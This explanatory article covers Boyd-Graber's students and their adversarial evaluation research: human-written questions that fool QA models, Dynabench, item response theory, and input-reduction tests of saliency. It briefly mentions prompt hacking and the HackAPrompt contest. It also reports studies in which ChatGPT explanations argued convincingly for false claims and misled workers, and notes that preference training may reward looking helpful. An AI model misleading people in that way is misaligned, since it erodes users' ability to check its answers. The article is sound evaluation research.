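# Jordan Boyd-Graber's students and the spread of his adversarial evaluation ideas

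## Who were Boyd-Graber's students, and what did they learn to test?

Jordan Boyd-Graber is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing. For most of his career he led a research group at the University of Maryland that built programs to answer trivia questions, then invited strong trivia players to beat the programs, trick them or work alongside them. Several of his former students went on to study the robustness and safety of AI systems, including how they behave when someone tries to make them fail. The Maryland group's influence on that later research is well documented in some cases and close to guesswork in others.

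Boyd-Graber earned his doctorate at Princeton in 2010 with a thesis on topic models, statistical methods that sort large collections of documents by theme. He became an assistant professor at Maryland that year, moved to the University of Colorado Boulder in 2014, returned to Maryland in 2017, and has been a full professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore since 2026. He also advised Maryland's student quiz team for years, and in 2015 his group's program beat the *Jeopardy!* champion Ken Jennings in an exhibition match.

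### The advising record

Boyd-Graber's CV lists 21 former doctoral students whom he supervised alone or with a colleague. Eight of them worked on topic models, as he had. Six worked on question answering: Mohit Iyyer, who started in 2012, and five who started in 2017 or later. The table includes six of the 21, along with three people who were never his doctoral students but did research in the group as undergraduates: Eric Wallace, Sander Schulhoff and Chenglei Si.

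| Person | Role in the group | Years | Topic | Latest known post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohit Iyyer | Doctoral student (co-adviser Hal Daumé III) | 2012–2017 | Deep learning for question answering | Associate professor, University of Maryland |
| Shi Feng | Doctoral student | 2017–2021 | User modeling of knowledge and ability for question answering | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
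| Pedro Rodriguez | Doctoral student | 2017–2021 | Evaluating machine intelligence with question answering | Research scientist, Meta |
| Denis Peskoff | Doctoral student | 2017–2021 | Human-in-the-loop data curation | Postdoctoral scholar, University of California, Berkeley |
| Chen Zhao | Doctoral student | 2018–2022 | Algorithms with structure for answering complex questions | Assistant professor, NYU Shanghai |
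| Yoo Yeon Sung | Doctoral student (information studies) | 2021–2025 | Adversarial examples for question answering and disinformation | Applied scientist, Hippocratic AI |
| Eric Wallace | Undergraduate researcher | 2018–2019 | Generating challenging questions for question answering | OpenAI, after doctoral study at Berkeley |
| Sander Schulhoff | Undergraduate researcher | 2020–2023 | Adversarial prompt engineering | Founder, Learn Prompting and HackAPrompt |
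| Chenglei Si | Undergraduate researcher | 2020–2023 | Answer equivalence (when two wordings count as the same answer) | Doctoral student, Stanford |

The years and topics come from Boyd-Graber. Most of the jobs come from *People*, the roster of Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP), the Maryland laboratory to which the group belonged. Wallace is not on that roster, and Boyd-Graber's entry for Wallace lists nothing after the Berkeley doctorate.

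Iyyer returned to Maryland in January 2025 with five of his graduate students, according to *Former CLIP Graduate Student Returns as Faculty Member* (2025), a news story from UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computer studies. Iyyer's own CV also dates the move to 2025, but Boyd-Graber's CV still lists him at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Rodriguez is still at Meta. His profile page there, *Pedro Rodriguez*, lists publications up to July 2026, though its biography is old enough to mention Facebook Reality Labs.

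Sources differ slightly on Peskoff's career. Boyd-Graber lists a postdoctoral post at Princeton followed by one at Berkeley, and the CLIP roster also lists Berkeley. But *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which Peskoff co-authored, gives his affiliation as Northwestern University, which Boyd-Graber doesn't mention. Peskoff's early papers appear under the name Peskov, which he changed to distinguish himself from the son of the Kremlin's spokesperson.

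Only some of the nine went into safety research. Feng did, and his George Washington University faculty page, *Shi Feng*, lists AI safety and alignment as his research area. Iyyer now works mainly on long texts, ways of evaluating them, and tools for creative writers. He also lists an interest in making detectors of machine-written text work even when someone paraphrases the text to evade them, which is close to the old Maryland work.

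### Quizbowl as an exam

The students learned to test whether a program knows something, rather than whether it is useful. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, trace the field to Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence at Manchester and Cyril Cleverdon's comparison of library card catalogues at Cranfield. Someone who consults a catalogue wants an answer they don't have, while a Turing-style examiner already has the answer and wants to find out whether the other party has it too. The Maryland group did most of its adversarial work as examiners. Rodriguez's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* (2021), calls the tests that researchers set for computers "exams", with human performance often serving as the reference point.

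The exam questions came from Quizbowl, a trivia contest between school or university teams. A moderator reads a question several sentences long, and any player who knows the answer can interrupt by buzzing in. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) includes a question whose answer is Puccini's opera *Madama Butterfly*. It opens with the aria "Un Bel Di", in which the heroine imagines the day her lover's boat will arrive. Next come the consul Sharpless, the only baritone role, and the maid Suzuki. Then the heroine blindfolds her child and stabs herself after her lover Pinkerton returns with a wife. Puccini's name, the American lieutenant and Cio-Cio San appear only in the last sentence.

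Quizbowl writers call this order, with hard clues first and easy ones last, pyramidal. It means that how early a player can buzz correctly reflects how much they know. An opera lover can buzz on the aria, somebody who saw the opera once may need Sharpless or the suicide, and a player with a general education waits for Puccini. But if a question about Paris began with "this capital of France", every player would know the answer at once, and the point would go to whoever buzzed first.

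Each answer shows both whether the player was right and how much of the question they needed. Wallace and colleagues had intermediate and expert players answer sixty questions from a high school national championship. On average, the players buzzed with 28.3% of the question unread and were right 84.2% of the time. An ordinary written test would have measured only accuracy, so two equally accurate players with very different depths of knowledge would have looked alike.

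The pyramid orders clues by how hard they are for humans, though. Few people can recall every aria in every opera by a given composer, so "Un Bel Di" comes first. A program that looks words up in an index can match an aria's title as easily as the name Puccini, and probably more easily, since the title points to one opera and Puccini wrote several. Wallace and colleagues report that a simple question-answering system solves the *Madama Butterfly* question as soon as it reaches the aria. They also note that the word "martensite" appears in Quizbowl only when the answer is steel, so an if-then rule is enough to answer correctly. A program can therefore buzz before the best human player without understanding opera or metallurgy.

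This holds for particular clues, but not necessarily for all hard ones. The simpler programs in the same paper got only about 10% of ordinary questions right after the first quarter of the text. The stronger system, from the company Studio Ousia, did well in the first half of ordinary questions, while human accuracy rose fastest in the last half. That system had already beaten a team of expert players 475 to 200 at a 2017 competition. But some questions were still very hard for the programs of the time, including those that used elaborate wordplay, combined several kinds of knowledge, or made it hard to work out whom "he" or "this man" referred to.

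Boyd-Graber had based a US National Science Foundation grant on this unevenness. The stated aim was to have people and computers answer questions together. According to the project summary on a University of Maryland page, people bring common sense and an ease with unusual phrasing, while computers can memorize and retrieve countless facts. A question writer can also use this contrast to make questions harder for a program. If the writer replaces the aria titles and the martensites with roundabout descriptions, the question may stay fair for people while the program loses the terms it relied on to find the answer.

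### Adversarial examples and the four ideas

A question rewritten this way is an adversarial example, an input that somebody makes or chooses so that a model gets it wrong but a competent person would not. The comparison with a person is necessary because any model will fail on garbled text or a question with no answer, and nobody learns anything from those failures.

The term comes from image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Changes to text are noticeable, and changing even one word may change the right answer. Wallace and colleagues describe how earlier researchers therefore made edits that could hardly alter the meaning, such as adding typos or turning "What has" into "What's". These edits lower a model's accuracy but find only shallow weaknesses. In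 2018 Iyyer, who had by then left Maryland, published a more ambitious method with colleagues, a program that rewrites the syntax of whole sentences. When Wallace and colleagues applied it to Quizbowl's paragraph-long questions, it produced a valid paraphrase only 3% of the time, which was a large part of their case for using people instead.

Adversarial evaluation means testing a model on inputs that someone has sought out because they expose its weaknesses. Since the questions are chosen for causing failures, a low score does not estimate how often the model fails in everyday use. The test can, however, provide a catalogue of the ways the model fails. The group described its work to the public in roughly those terms in *Seeing How Computers Think When Answering Questions* (2019), a University of Maryland news release about the roughly 1,200 questions that Wallace and colleagues collected.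 In it, the researchers present the work as a way to see what computers actually understand.

Four ideas from the group recur in later research. The first to draw wide notice was the use of human adversaries, in which people who know a subject well write questions while watching a model's answers, and revise them until the model fails. Feng, Wallace and others also found that a program's explanations, such as the words it highlights as important and the confidence it attaches to an answer, may mislead people about what the answer is based on. Prompt hacking, which means typing something that gets a language model to disregard its instructions, is the subject of a 2023 competition paper whose authors include Schulhoff, Si and Boyd-Graber, according to University of Maryland's *Pubs (Category)*. Rodriguez and co-authors borrowed item response theory from educational testing. This statistical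 model estimates the skill of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, so a ranking of models no longer has to treat every question as equally informative.

### What would count as influence

Many groups began attacking language models at about the same time, so a later paper can closely resemble the Maryland work without having been influenced by it. The evidence for influence falls into three levels of strength.

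The best evidence that Boyd-Graber's ideas spread is a student who published a method with him and then used it elsewhere, because bylines and dates are enough to establish the link. But students also pick up ideas from other places. Wallace spent 2018 and 2019 in the group and then went to Berkeley for a doctorate. Feng, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Shi Feng*, held postdoctoral posts at Chicago and New York University before joining George Washington University. For either of them, a specific technique that appears in a Maryland paper and again in a later one is much stronger evidence of Maryland's influence than a general interest in making models fail.

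A credit in print is weaker and much more common. A citation normally means that the later authors knew of the earlier paper, and it may appear alongside ten others in a background section. It shows that the earlier work shaped theirs only if they say they took a procedure or dataset from it.

Two papers can also be similar without sharing an author or one citing the other. The two groups may have had the same idea independently, or both may have taken it from a third source, so similarity alone doesn't support a claim that one paper's ideas came from the other.

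Neither adversarial testing of language systems nor the use of people as adversaries began with Boyd-Graber's group. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, at Stanford, published an adversarial test of reading comprehension in 2017. They took passages that came with questions and added a sentence that resembled an answer but wasn't one. The average score of sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. People played a small part in writing the added sentences. A program drafted most of them, and paid workers corrected the grammar. Wallace and colleagues cite Jia and Liang for both the general approach and the distractor technique.

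Allyson Ettinger and colleagues came closer to the idea of human adversaries. Also in 2017, they organized a contest in which some teams built language systems and others wrote sentences to break them. Wallace and colleagues cite this work too, and note that Ettinger's breakers wrote their examples independently of any particular model, whereas the Quizbowl writers could watch a model's guesses change as they typed. The contest came partly from the same laboratory as the Quizbowl work. Ettinger is not on Boyd-Graber's list of students, but the CLIP roster includes Ettinger among the laboratory's own doctoral alumni, and one of the co-authors was Daumé, who had advised Iyyer together with Boyd-Graber. A later project that recruits people to break a language system could therefore descend as easily from Ettinger's contest as from the Quizbowl work. If the project also gives writers live feedback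 from the model, it resembles the Quizbowl work more specifically, but showing influence would still require a shared author or a citation.

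## Can people write questions that fool machines, and how should the results be scored?

Quizbowl players write hard but fair questions for their own tournaments, which was the skill the Maryland group needed. Wallace and colleagues put a question-answering program on a web page and invited the Quizbowl community to try to stump it.

### How the authors worked

The author typed a question while the page listed the program's five best guesses. If the top guess was right, the page showed where in the question the program had first reached it. Another panel highlighted the words that counted most towards the guess, although such highlighting isn't always reliable. The author tried to make the program fail, or at least to delay its correct answer as long as possible. An author who couldn't do either could still submit the question.

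The question writers tried to fool two programs. One was a retrieval system that matched the question's words against a search index. The other was a neural network that read the words in order and chose among about 25,000 possible answers.

The paper gives the example of a question about Johannes Brahms. The question's writer starts with Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms some pieces that became the basis of the *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The program identifies Brahms almost immediately. Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms, so the writer replaces it with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and adds that Ignaz Pleyel may have written the theme. The program then guesses Chopin. When the writer names the *Variations* in the next sentence, the program answers correctly again, but it fails after the writer translates the title into German.

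A music lover can still answer this question, but some of its tricks are shallower than others. Identifying the archivist takes a step of reasoning, while the German title would fool only a program that couldn't translate it.

115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. The researchers sorted a random sample of 100 by what made them hard, and a question could fall into more than one category. Paraphrase appeared in 38%. The network linked "the taking of one's own life" to suicide, but it answered Arthur Miller when an author asked for a "self-inflicted method of death". Another 25% needed several steps of reasoning. When a question asked for the man honored by the building where the "I Have a Dream" speech was given, the program answered Martin Luther King Jr. instead of Abraham Lincoln. The remaining category, clues that were new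 to the programs, covered 26%. These questions are a weaker test of understanding, since a program can hardly use a fact it was never given.

### What happened to people and programs

To check that people could still answer the new questions, the researchers mixed sixty of them with the sixty championship questions described earlier. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right, against 84.2% of the regular ones, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the new questions, with 41.6% of the question unread, against 28.3% for the regular ones, a statistically significant difference. So the new questions were no harder for people, and may have been a little easier.

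Programs did much worse on these questions. One program, a deep averaging network, used a design that Iyyer had published with Boyd-Graber in 2015, which averages the numerical representations of a question's words. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first batch, even though the writers wrote that batch to fool the retrieval system and never saw the network's guesses.

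In the second batch, questions aimed at the retrieval system again fooled the neural models, but questions aimed at the neural network did little harm to the retrieval system. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because question writers beat the retrieval system, which matches specific words, by removing recognizable names that the neural models also needed. The neural network was more sensitive to phrasing. For instance, it could identify Tiananmen Square from a reference to the *World Economic Herald* until a writer added an unfamiliar clue about "the history of shaving", a joke about a poster of Communist leaders with less and less facial hair. Unfamiliar clues had little effect on the retrieval system.

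The group also staged live matches. Studio Ousia's system, which had won the 2017 match against experts, lost 300–30 to a comparable team on forty questions written to fool the retrieval system. At a second event, seven human teams played various programs on more than 400 questions written to fool the neural network. The humans won every match, though some of the weaker teams had close games.

Automatic rewriting would have taken less human effort, but it did not work on whole paragraphs. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), by Iyyer, John Wieting and colleagues, describes the paraphrasing program mentioned earlier. The program takes a sentence and a target syntactic pattern, and paraphrases the sentence to fit the pattern. An attacker can generate many paraphrases and keep the ones that change a model's answer. Few of the paraphrases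 of Quizbowl questions were valid, and those changed only the syntax, whereas the person who wrote the Brahms question used a fact about Pohl's career.

The drawback of using human authors is the need to recruit them. Wallace and colleagues recommend their procedure for fields that already have a pool of talented writers, but most language tasks have no community like Quizbowl's.

### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

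Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), at Facebook AI Research and the University of North Carolina, tried the same kind of work with ordinary paid workers in *Adversarial NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or is neutral. A worker received a passage and a target label, then wrote statements until the model misjudged one or the attempts ran out. Other workers checked the statements that fooled the model. In one example, a crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto a rugby pitch. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labelled that statement neutral.

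After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and asked the workers to fool that one. Over three rounds they collected about 163,000 training examples. The share of statements confirmed as model errors fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.6% in the third, while the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Untrained workers could evidently write statements that fooled the models, at least when the statements were short and about a passage in front of them.

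Nie and colleagues give the Quizbowl work limited credit. They name three inspirations: a 2017 game in which workers train software agents over several rounds, Ettinger's contest between builders and breakers, and a 2019 project on offensive language in dialogue. They mention *Trick Me If You Can* only in their survey of related work, as a procedure in which trivia experts produced a small set of challenge questions, and don't say they took anything from it.

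The link is weaker still for Dynabench, the public platform that grew out of this line of work. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to fool current models at four tasks, which are updated with new models as better ones are developed. The site shows a model's confidence in each label and can display how much each word contributed, much like the Quizbowl interface. But the paper doesn't cite *Trick Me If You Can*. It cites a different paper by Wallace and Feng, on short phrases that cause errors across many inputs.

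Direct links came later, in *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), which Rodriguez co-authored. It presents software for adding tasks to Dynabench. Adding a task had previously taken months of programming, but with Dynatask it required only a short configuration file. The paper cites *Trick Me If You Can* where it reports that a team from Facebook AI and the University of Maryland had begun collecting Quizbowl questions on the platform. By then Dynabench had gathered about 559,000 examples across 24 tasks.

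Wallace, by then a doctoral student at Berkeley, interned at Facebook AI Research and ran the longest test of the method. He and his coauthors, Adina Williams, Robin Jia and Douwe Kiela, cite *Trick Me If You Can* first when they define adversarial data collection, and thank Rodriguez for feedback. In *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) listed both this study and Dynatask among the Dynabench team's recent work. So the Maryland group contributed to Dynabench's development, though nothing in its founding paper indicates that the idea came from them.

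### Does adversarial data make better models?

Questions that expose a model's mistakes might also be good material for training the next one. To test this, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 question writers to try to fool a model called BERT, try to fool another called ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same passages, and the researchers matched the number of training questions per passage before comparing the results.

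Compared with models trained on ordinary questions, models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on twelve outside datasets. BERT, for example, did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten percentage points on six of those nine. One of the exceptions was DROP, which its creators had also collected adversarially.

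The experiment suggests this is because writers who are paid a bonus each time they fool the model drift towards whatever it is bad at. Among the held-out questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large set written without a model. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers asked about them less. A random selection of the adversarial writers' questions, including ones that hadn't fooled the model, generally made better training data than only the questions that had fooled it.

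*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) partly answers this objection. Kaushik and colleagues had collected data in a single round, so their writers faced the same model throughout and had little reason to look for new weaknesses. Wallace's team collected natural language inference examples over twenty rounds, using only ten passages. One group of workers wrote without a model, another faced a fixed model, and a third faced a model the researchers retrained after each round. The researchers and some invited experts separately wrote about 1,000 test statements without a model.

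For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By round twenty the order had reversed, and the model trained on data from the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies about 79% for the other model, while people scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements were more varied and contained fewer accidental giveaways. Each cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement, but a smaller number of them improved the model more.

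However, the gain was confined to statements about the same ten passages, and all the models scored about the same on two outside datasets. Many rounds therefore seem to remove the early disadvantage of adversarial data without making a model more reliable on unfamiliar material. The Dynabench paper had already recommended mixing adversarial with ordinary data in training, partly because earlier work had found that purely adversarial training hurt performance on normal questions.

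### Does it make a fair test?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise a separate problem with building a test from one model's failures. A new model can top the ranking either by making fewer errors or by making different ones, because the test contains nothing that would reveal the new errors. The test may also leave out whole skills that the original model had mastered, even though the task requires them.

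In the second round of Adversarial NLI, for example, workers wrote questions to fool RoBERTa models, which were stronger than BERT on the standard tests. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on these questions and BERT scored 32.6%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so BERT did better because the questions weren't written to fool it.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They propose having writers face several different models at once, and scoring new models on all earlier rounds as well as on good fixed tests. Using several models should reduce the effect of any one model's faults, though they concede that future models can't be included. Bowman and Dahl still see a role for human adversaries. They would keep an ordinary test for routine use and hold occasional competitions to see how hard it is to find each system's failures. The Quizbowl matches did something close to this, as did Schulhoff's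 later HackAPrompt contest for prompt hacking. Bowman and Dahl also cite a 2020 paper by Boyd-Graber and Benjamin Börschinger on what dataset designers can learn from trivia contests.

Bowman and Dahl also complain that distinguishing a model that is 98% accurate from one that is 98.1% accurate takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%. Most of those questions would be wasted, since both models would get them right. A better scoring method would identify the questions that separate the models.

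### Scoring questions along with models

Item response theory, the model borrowed from educational testing, does this. Rodriguez, Joe Barrow and colleagues brought it to the rankings of language systems in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), with Boyd-Graber as the senior author. Their fullest version gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\theta - \beta)}}$$

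where θ is the model's skill and β the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. Discriminability, γ, controls how steeply the chance of success rises as skill overtakes difficulty. Feasibility, λ, is the highest chance that any model can reach, however skilled. It may be well below 1 if the official answer is wrong, for example. The method starts with a table of which models got which questions right, and estimates all four quantities together.

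Suppose two models have skills of 1 and 0, and a question has feasibility 1, discriminability 2 and difficulty 0. The stronger model has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly and the weaker one 0.50. If the difficulty is 4 instead, the chances are about 0.002 and 0.0003. Both models will almost certainly fail, so the question barely distinguishes them. With the difficulty back at 0, lowering the feasibility to 0.5 would halve both chances, to 0.44 and 0.25, and narrow the gap from 38 percentage points to 19.

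This matters especially for adversarial tests, because a question that every current model fails can't help rank those models. It becomes useful for ranking only when some models start to answer it correctly.

Rodriguez and colleagues applied the method to SQuAD, a widely used reading test from Stanford, using the answers of 161 systems to its nearly 12,000 development questions. When they ranked the systems on different small samples of questions, rankings by estimated skill agreed with one another better than rankings by plain accuracy, whatever the sample size. The method also helped to find bad questions. A question has negative discriminability when weaker systems get it right more often than stronger ones, and the researchers found many more mistakes in the answer key among such questions. One was marked unanswerable even though the passage contained the answer.

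The fit still can't show whether a difficult question is fair, because the table includes only machines. Machines can fail in the same pattern on a demanding question and on one too vague to answer, so someone has to put the questions to people to tell the two apart.

### Hard for models but not for people

Yoo Yeon Sung, Maharshi Gor and colleagues, again including Boyd-Graber, combined item response theory with human adversaries in *Is Your Benchmark Truly Adversarial?* (2025). Their measure, AdvScore, is based mainly on a margin, the probability that people answer a question correctly minus the probability that models do, both estimated from their actual answers. The margin is 0.5 if people succeed 90% of the time and models 40%, but only 0.1 if people succeed 10% of the time and models never do, so an author gains little by writing a question that almost nobody can answer. AdvScore also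 penalizes questions on which skilled people disagree, a likely sign of ambiguity, and rewards those that separate stronger from weaker answerers.

Sung and colleagues used 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models to track how adversarial datasets aged between 2020 and 2024. As models improved, humans lost their advantage on questions that had once fooled the models. The researchers also wrote a new question set, AdvQA, using the score as a guide. It scored higher than older adversarial sets, including the questions from *Trick Me If You Can*. Because they designed AdvQA with the score in mind, this result is better evidence that people can write questions to suit the measure than that the measure is valid.

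AdvScore clearly builds on the group's earlier work, but item response theory had reached language research before Rodriguez's 2021 leaderboard paper. In *Building an Evaluation Scale Using Item Response Theory* (2016), John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu used people's answers to estimate the difficulty of inference questions, then placed a neural network on the same scale. Lalor also co-authored the leaderboard paper, so the method may well have come to Maryland through him.

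In the same year, Clara Vania, Bowman and colleagues published *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. They fitted the model to the results of 18 language models on 29 datasets and found that several popular tests, including the standard ones for natural language inference, could no longer distinguish between strong systems. Both 2021 papers appeared at the same conference, which suggests that the two groups worked in parallel.

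Indexes of general AI capability have since used the same kind of curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discriminability. It uses overall scores on whole benchmarks, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues used single questions. None of Boyd-Graber's students co-wrote it, and the curve is far older than the Maryland paper, so the shared method alone does not show that the group's work influenced Ho and colleagues.

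## When do a model's answers and explanations mislead people?

The highlights could guide Quizbowl writers only if the program relied on the marked words. In 2018, Feng, Wallace and others in the group tested whether such highlights can be trusted and found reasons to doubt them.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from a common definition of word importance. A model reads an input **x** and gives the answer y. Deleting the i-th word usually changes the model's confidence in y, and the size of the drop is that word's importance:

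$$I_i = p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) - p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to y, and **x**₋ᵢ is the input without the i-th word. If removing a word lowers the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.50, the word's importance is 0.30. Calculating this exactly requires running the model once for every word. The researchers instead estimated all the values at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Wallace and Feng later used a related shortcut in their paper on error-causing phrases.

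Feng and colleagues deleted the words with low importance instead of highlighting the words with high importance. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the importance of the rest, stopping when another deletion would change the model's answer. A more thorough version considers several unimportant words as candidates for deletion at each step to find the shortest input that preserves the answer. If importance means what it seems to mean, the remaining words should justify the answer.

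One passage in SQuAD, the reading test, says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments instead. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with 0.78 confidence. When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

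On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words, statements in a natural language inference test to 1.50, and questions about pictures to 2.30.

To check whether people need the missing words, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly and gave crowd workers either the original or the reduced version. On SQuAD, the workers' score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the official answer, fell from 80.58 with the original questions to 31.72 with the reduced ones. Other workers chose between a reduced question and one that had lost the same number of words at random. They preferred the reduced one only 53.70% of the time, so the remaining words looked almost arbitrary to them.

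The workers probably scored above zero because they still had the passage. The model had it too, and could perhaps pick out a likely answer with little help from the question. Its confidence is harder to justify, and Feng and colleagues attribute it to poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer to a proper question, but doesn't teach it to lower its confidence when given only a fragment.

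Another question asks where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the passage gives one site for the Broncos and another for the Panthers. Input reduction deletes "Broncos" first. After that, no person could tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence barely changes. A highlighting display would have been accurate here, because it would have left "Broncos" unmarked and shown that the model barely relied on the word. Other displays are unstable, and someone who looks at only one can't tell. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion elsewhere.

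The researchers tried to repair the models with further training that maximized

$$\sum_{(\mathbf{x},y)} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}} H\big(p(y \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big)$$

The left-hand sum rewards correct answers to ordinary inputs. The right-hand sum, over the reduced inputs, rewards entropy, H, which is highest when the model gives every possible answer equal probability. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

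Afterwards the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The mean length of reduced SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, but inference statements grew only to 2.20 words and picture questions to 2.87. People scored 51.61 on the new reduced SQuAD questions, up from 31.72 but still far below their score on complete ones. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

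The one-word questions, the confidence figures and the gains from the repair all come from 2018 models. Each of the three main models did a single task, unlike later general-purpose language models. A model built differently gave the same answer to reduced inference statements 81.3% of the time, but it was of the same generation. The point about method is more durable, because an importance score measures how a model reacts to losing one word from one input, which may reveal little about how it uses several words together.

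### Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to a person deciding whether to believe the model. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied usefulness separately from accuracy by giving Quizbowl players a simple retrieval program as a teammate. Because the program worked by retrieval, the passages and words it displayed were the ones that had produced its guess.

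The question appeared word by word, and the program updated its guesses every four words. The page could show the program's ten best guesses with scores, the passages that supported the top guess, and highlights on the matching words. The researchers switched each aid on or off at random. The player decided when to buzz and what to answer. The analysis covers 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 crowd workers, who answered 600.

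The most helpful aid was highlights for the experts and supporting passages for the novices. Having both at once helped the experts further, but not the novices. With the aids, novices buzzed about as early as experts did but were right less often. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions. Part of the difference may be because the experts played against one another and the novices played alone.

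Experts could also be misled into rejecting a correct guess. In one case, the program correctly guessed Copernicus. Its supporting passage said that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", which was the fact the question described. Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, apparently because of the word "not".

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether fluent explanations written by language models make people better at verifying claims. They name the Quizbowl experiment as the closest earlier work. Feng and Chen Zhao, who was by then at NYU Shanghai, are among the paper's seven authors. According to Boyd-Graber's CV, Zhao had already published with him and Si on calibration in question answering.

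Eighty crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset Boyd-Graber helped create, in which people write claims to fool other people. One group had no help. Each of the other four groups saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim, or the passages with the single explanation. The verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was correct for 78% of the claims.

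| Help | Workers' accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Workers' accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all the claims, workers were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), and the explanation took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Where ChatGPT was wrong, though, workers who read its explanation did worse than workers with no help. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, and many wrote that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject.

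Adding the passages did not significantly help, even though workers spent longer reading. Arguments on both sides reduced misplaced trust, but they also lowered accuracy where ChatGPT had been right, because ChatGPT could argue well for falsehoods. It supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by writing that he ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth.

The two-sided condition resembles a one-round debate, a method in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. The result is a limited warning for such methods, because the study used the summer 2023 version of GPT-3.5, unusually hard claims, and only 16 people per group. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but people might not notice the ones that remained.

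### Preference and delegation

Developers commonly train language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. This assumes that people can tell which answer will help them.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which Feng and Boyd-Graber co-wrote, tested the assumption. The researchers had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. A plan for finding where the first tsar was born might start with finding out who the first tsar was. The 126 participants chose which plan they expected to help more, then worked through a randomly assigned plan. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

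A plan counted as helpful if people who used it answered correctly and quickly. Since a strong solver can succeed with a poor plan, the researchers used item response theory to separate each plan's helpfulness from the skill of the people who received it.

People preferred the more helpful of two plans less than 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Automated judges did no better, and neither did an AI agent that tried the plans itself. People did about equally well with the plans they had preferred and the ones they had not, so individual taste doesn't explain the result. They tended to like plans that were short and repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. Some of the low accuracy may come from pairs in which both plans were decent. Even so, a model trained on such choices will partly learn to look helpful.

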